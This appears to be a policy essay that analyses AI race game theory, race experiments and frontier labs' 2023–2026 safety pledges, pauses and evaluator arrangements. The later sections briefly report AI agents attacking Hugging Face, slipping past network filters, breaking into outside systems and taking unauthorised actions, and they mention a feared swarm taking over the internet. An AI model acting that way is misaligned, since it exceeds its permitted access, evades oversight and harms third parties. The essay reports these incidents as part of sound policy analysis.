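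This does not show that bare promises work, because the agreement is a conditional pledge with a large penalty for breaking it, and someone has to see the unsafe work to punish it. The danger is also easier to manage than a shared catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (2019) set out the underlying race model, in which the risk falls only on the developer that works unsafely. This gives developers a stronger private reason to be careful than they would have if a rival's system could ruin them both.

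Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a shared catastrophe and finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, would make an enormous difference in the main scenario:

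| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One follows the common rule alone | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for its rivals | – | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If all three laboratories merely promised to follow the rule, each would gain by speeding up again, because it would get the full benefit of arriving early but bear only part of the added risk. Restraint by one laboratory alone would still achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Its rivals would also slow down somewhat, but this depends on the size of the prize. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

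Promises about safety work have a different weakness, because laboratories that do more of it would also race harder. If all three laboratories raised safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing power, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

Gan's numbers describe a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to spend 50% on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. A more important limit for pledges is that each laboratory chooses one level of research and keeps it for the whole period. The model leaves out conditional restraint because no laboratory can speed up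 in response to a rival's broken promise.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain restraint because they can respond to each other. Each keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. In the middle range of risk, the threat of a permanent race is credible and makes cheating unprofitable. The companies need no penalty for breaking their word, but each has to see what the other is doing.

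Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* describes companies whose systems improve with longer development but which can gain a first-mover advantage by releasing early. Rivals can see when a company releases a system but usually can't see how thoroughly it was tested, so they can check a promise not to release before a certain date much more easily than a promise to test properly.

### What developers know about each other

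A developer may use its best systems internally for months before releasing them, so much of its progress is hidden from rivals. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A developer that secretly races gains a lead before its rival can respond and keeps that lead once the open race begins. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive.

The companies can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the example above, assume that the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, and that one unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation then shows that restraint holds with a delay of up to about 0.61 units at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only up to about 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. Below 0.5, it fails even with the shortest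 delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before a release.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that extra teams and greater enmity between them could increase the danger, and were surprised to find that more information could too. A team that learns it is in a close race has more reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its position may be more careful.

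These results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to respond to a rival's conduct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, information is valuable because it makes such a response possible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads greatly improve a state's chance of winning.

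A rival's character can be as uncertain as its progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each company worry that the other is a type that will never stop, much like a committed aggressor. Stopping is permanent in this model, and companies learn about a rival's stop after a delay. They consider a case where each would stop if its rival did, and find three levels of trust:

- **Low trust:** both companies race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
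- **Intermediate trust:** stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- **High trust:** two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate trust, faster news about a rival's decision can at first stop immediate stopping from being an equilibrium. Each company would like the other to stop first, and it loses less by waiting for confirmation when news arrives faster. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the news travels fast enough. A promise could help only if it raised trust.

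### Races in the laboratory

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was a major challenge in role-playing exercises about AI races, and that competition between companies could lead them to ignore or minimise safety.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a more controlled test. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step per round, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. A winner could lose everything in a setback, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%,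 60% or 90%.

The rules determine which conflict game each version resembles. These are a player's average payoffs, calculated from the published rules, if both players make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

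In the 10% version, the players do slightly better if both take risks. The 60% and 90% versions are stag hunts. A player in the 60% version should choose safety if the chance that the rival will race is below about 32%, while in the 90% version even a 97% chance is not quite enough to justify racing. Players who reasoned this way would have behaved very differently in these two versions.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The results the researchers emphasise come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants in 172 pairs. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development rose by more than 80%. Players who started with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later.

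The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. There is stronger evidence that players responded to a rival's last move, as one would expect if aggression provokes aggression.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models and added versions with up to five players. The models did not share a common strategy. Two models could make unsafe choices equally often but respond differently to the risk, to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding competitors did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe choices.

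Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Describing the same game differently, or doing the arithmetic for them, could change their later choices. This makes it risky to treat a model's choices as evidence of a strategy, let alone as a forecast of what a company would do.

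Neither human players nor language models could exchange messages in this race, so the results are only a baseline for measuring the effect of promises. The 60% version would suit a test of that effect, because mutual safety gives the highest payoff there but requires trust. An experimenter using language models would also have to check that they could follow the game, since a model might break a promise only because it had lost track of the race.

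## What AI developers have pledged and what they and their rivals then did

AI developers have been promising restraint since 2023, long enough for their rivals to respond. The public record can't show what would have happened without those promises, but it does show what each promise required, who could check it, and what reasons companies gave when they held back.

### Promises made before 2026

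In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more had signed by the middle of 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outside testers, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The promises did not depend on what rivals did. The government appointed nobody to check them and set no penalty for breaking them.

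Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights and kept quiet about its defences as a precaution, but a rival deciding whether to trust it would have had little besides these disclosures to go on. The scores can't show what the commitments achieved, because they don't compare the signatories with similar companies that had promised nothing.

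At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Most of the large American developers published a framework, and several other signatories missed the deadline. Because each company set its own thresholds and did most of the measuring, outsiders could check whether a framework existed but not whether the company followed it.

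A developer may face little penalty for breaking a promise, even one that anyone can check. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had revised the system in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level, but these lacked the detailed warning signs it had originally promised. Discovery was almost certain because all the evidence was in public documents, and the penalty was an unfavourable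 article.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Everyone can see a rival's release, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

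Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change keeps Anthropic from falling behind by pausing alone, but it also releases the company from its promise when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be strongest. Two companies with equally good models could race each other under conditional pledges like this one without either breaking its word.

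In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down on condition that every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The criticism is fair, because any single company could prevent the condition from being met. A company with no wish to slow down could have made the same offer just as safely, so rivals could not infer Anthropic's preferences from it.

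In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, wanting to make such a condition workable, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

### The September call to slow down

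On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. His second was that in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

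He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

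Regardless of what its rivals did, Anthropic committed to the first step only, which was to let evaluators observe it. It did not promise to slow down, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But he described the evaluators as the key to verifying any later promise about speed. Without verification, penalties for breaking such a promise have little effect.

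Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

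The companies went on releasing models, which broke no promise because nobody had promised to stop. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, although 9to5Google and other outlets reported that few customers could use it at first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

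On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known by its older name, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could make a breach easier to discover, but a company that ignored the auditor would risk only its reputation and the administration's displeasure.

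### How much the evaluators could see

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised openness, but they did not give up control easily. Before Anthropic announced its arrangements, Reuters reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms that the company announced on 15 October:

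- Six employees of METR, the testing organisation, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they hide.
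- Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before it publishes.

Security specialists disagreed about the value of this access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and thought six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, praised the commitment but concluded that companies had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual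 property to hide.

For a separate study, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for these conclusions, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

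Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a difficulty for any agreement between rivals, because the details that would best prove how fast a company is moving may also help its competitors catch up.

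McCandlish also said that this study began well before the September commitment and was separate from it, so the commitment did not produce the most revealing outside look at Anthropic in 2026.

The study let people compare Anthropic's conduct with its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood.

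### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both made new statements on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and the company said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for security and alignment and said no incident had prompted it.

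Anthropic promised at the White House in 2023 to protect its model weights, and three years later it was still finding a lot of work to do. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that when the company delayed the model, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

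The company also began an experimental 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on all leading developers. Neither of Anthropic's own steps depends on what rivals do.

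A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise over time. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and invited every leading developer to make the same commitment.

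Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people included no first limit, no body to verify compliance and no penalty. OpenAI did decide to publish its own perplexity figures over time, although they are useful to competitors. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing a model has to an IQ. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so even if the company is sincere, they remain claims until outsiders can measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

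Altman called his proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces in full. OpenAI also disagrees with Anthropic about enforcement. It relies on standards shared between laboratories, while Anthropic wants a law.

### Whether the delay was real, and whether it mattered

Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin in January. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because the company decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. Tech Trenches found no commitment to log which jobs use the new model or to publish such a log. METR's staff inside the company might notice a violation, but nobody has said that looking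 for one is their job.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, is better evidence for the delay. In its risk section, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new leading model for more than a month to improve its protection against the theft of model weights, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. American law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches treats the delays described in the prospectus and the essay as the same one, and concedes that this legal risk makes it likely that Anthropic did postpone something.

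That seems right, though the prospectus is stronger evidence about the past than about January. Legal liability also does more to deter a company from omitting a risk than from exaggerating one.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and much of what it learns will go into the next model anyway.

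The 14-day wait looks more important in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The proposed law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the announcement that got the headlines was the smaller of the two.

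Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of whether the delay was expensive. The shares rose 15.9% on the day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

Lifland and his colleagues welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with much of it. They want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. His answer would show whether he believes Anthropic is in a stag hunt or would prefer to go on even if all its rivals stopped. In January he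 had said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined.

Tech Trenches is more suspicious of the whole campaign because Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. It also compares the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October. Under that draft, the government could have halted a model only by going to court over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The November proposal would give the government much broader powers. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the leak drew criticism, but a company's private requests are usually better evidence of its preferences than its published essays.

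### Which pledges cost something

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) offer a way to sort these promises in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that an audience will punish the speaker for breaking.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, and the speaker cannot get them back.
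- **Instalment costs** continue for as long as the speaker keeps the commitment.
- **Reducible costs** are also paid at the start, but the speaker can recover them over time by behaving as promised.

In 2022, Anthropic decided to hold back the first version of Claude until other companies had released similar products. This was a real sacrifice, but it did not restrain OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT that November. Few people knew about the decision at the time, and rivals who had not heard of it could not respond to it.

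The paper appeared before most of these pledges, so the table applies its categories to them:

| Pledge | Depends on rivals? | Who can check it | What breaking it would cost | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | The public, in part | Bad publicity | Hands tied loosely |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | The public can see whether a framework exists | Bad publicity | Hands tied loosely |
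| OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | Yes, if a rival releases a risky system | The public, if OpenAI announces a change | Bad publicity | Hands tied, with an escape clause |
| Anthropic's revised pause rule, February 2026 | Yes, it needs a significant lead | Mostly Anthropic | Bad publicity | Hands tied, with an escape clause |
| Anthropic's offer to slow down, June 2026 | Yes, on all of them | Nobody until every rival slows down | Nothing until then | Costless |
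| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, September 2026 | No | METR | METR could object publicly | Hands tied, plus instalment costs |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | An external auditor | Bad publicity and political displeasure | Hands tied loosely |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No | Mostly Anthropic | Legal risk if the prospectus was false | Sunk cost |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | No | Anthropic, perhaps METR | Bad publicity, if anyone found out | Instalment costs |
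| OpenAI's perplexity figures, November 2026 | No | Only OpenAI | Bad publicity, if anyone found out | Sunk cost, if the figures are true |
| OpenAI's promise never to give up human control | No | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Costless |

None of the pledges is a clear case of a reducible cost. Anthropic's secure computing clusters come closest, because they are expensive to build but will pay for themselves if they prevent a theft of model weights. They are a weak signal of restraint, however, because a company that meant to race would also want to protect its weights.

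The pledges about evaluators are the strongest on this list, even though they don't directly restrain anyone, because six outsiders working in the building are hard to remove quietly. The sunk costs are harder to judge, because a delay is a sacrifice only if the company could have used the time better. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a real sacrifice from a delay that Anthropic needed anyway to fix its security.

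### What made companies hold back

Companies did hold back several times in 2026. The reasons they gave are the best available evidence of the cause:

| When | Who | What it stopped or postponed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some training | Its models had broken into real systems |
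| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Its agents had got around restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment |

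Most of these pauses followed a company's own incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached outside systems during security tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that the company then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, until it had built a system to block such attempts. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause in training to that disclosure and to a second incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

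Press reports attribute OpenAI's September pause to the company's own problems, though its timing, within two weeks of Altman's support for Amodei's call, could also fit a response to a rival. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that slipped past network filters on 20 September, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, it held back without any assurance that its rivals would do the same.

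KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Google and Meta. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. A rival trying to judge how carefully Google was working would not have known about the break-ins for four months.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. OpenAI's statement of 30 November can't have caused it, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in October. Anthropic might have been reacting to OpenAI's September pause, but the prospectus and the essay both give security as a reason, and protecting weights from theft is worthwhile regardless of what OpenAI does.

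Anthropic may also be acting because it expects regulation. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a first move towards the framework he wants Congress to adopt. A company that expects such rules, or hopes to shape them, has a reason to follow them early. A law would also bind its rivals, which a voluntary pledge cannot do. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, can afford the extra work more easily than a smaller laboratory trying to catch up.

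The reasons companies give are also cheap talk, and a company may prefer to credit its conscience rather than a competitor. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said of any of these pauses that a rival's promise made it safe to hold back, even though both have argued for common standards and being able to say so would have helped their argument.

The clearest case of one pledge leading to another is Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. It shows that a company can quickly copy a rival's commitment when the commitment is popular and does not require it to slow down. Amodei believes this kind of influence is common. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries some recruits may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants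 to hear. Even if Amodei is right, rivals are responding to the risk of losing staff, not to a belief that Anthropic will hold back.

Competition has more visibly weakened restraint. OpenAI's escape clause and Anthropic's revised pause rule both allow less caution because of what rivals might do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only if the industry did. Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait go a little beyond that. But Anthropic also told investors in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.
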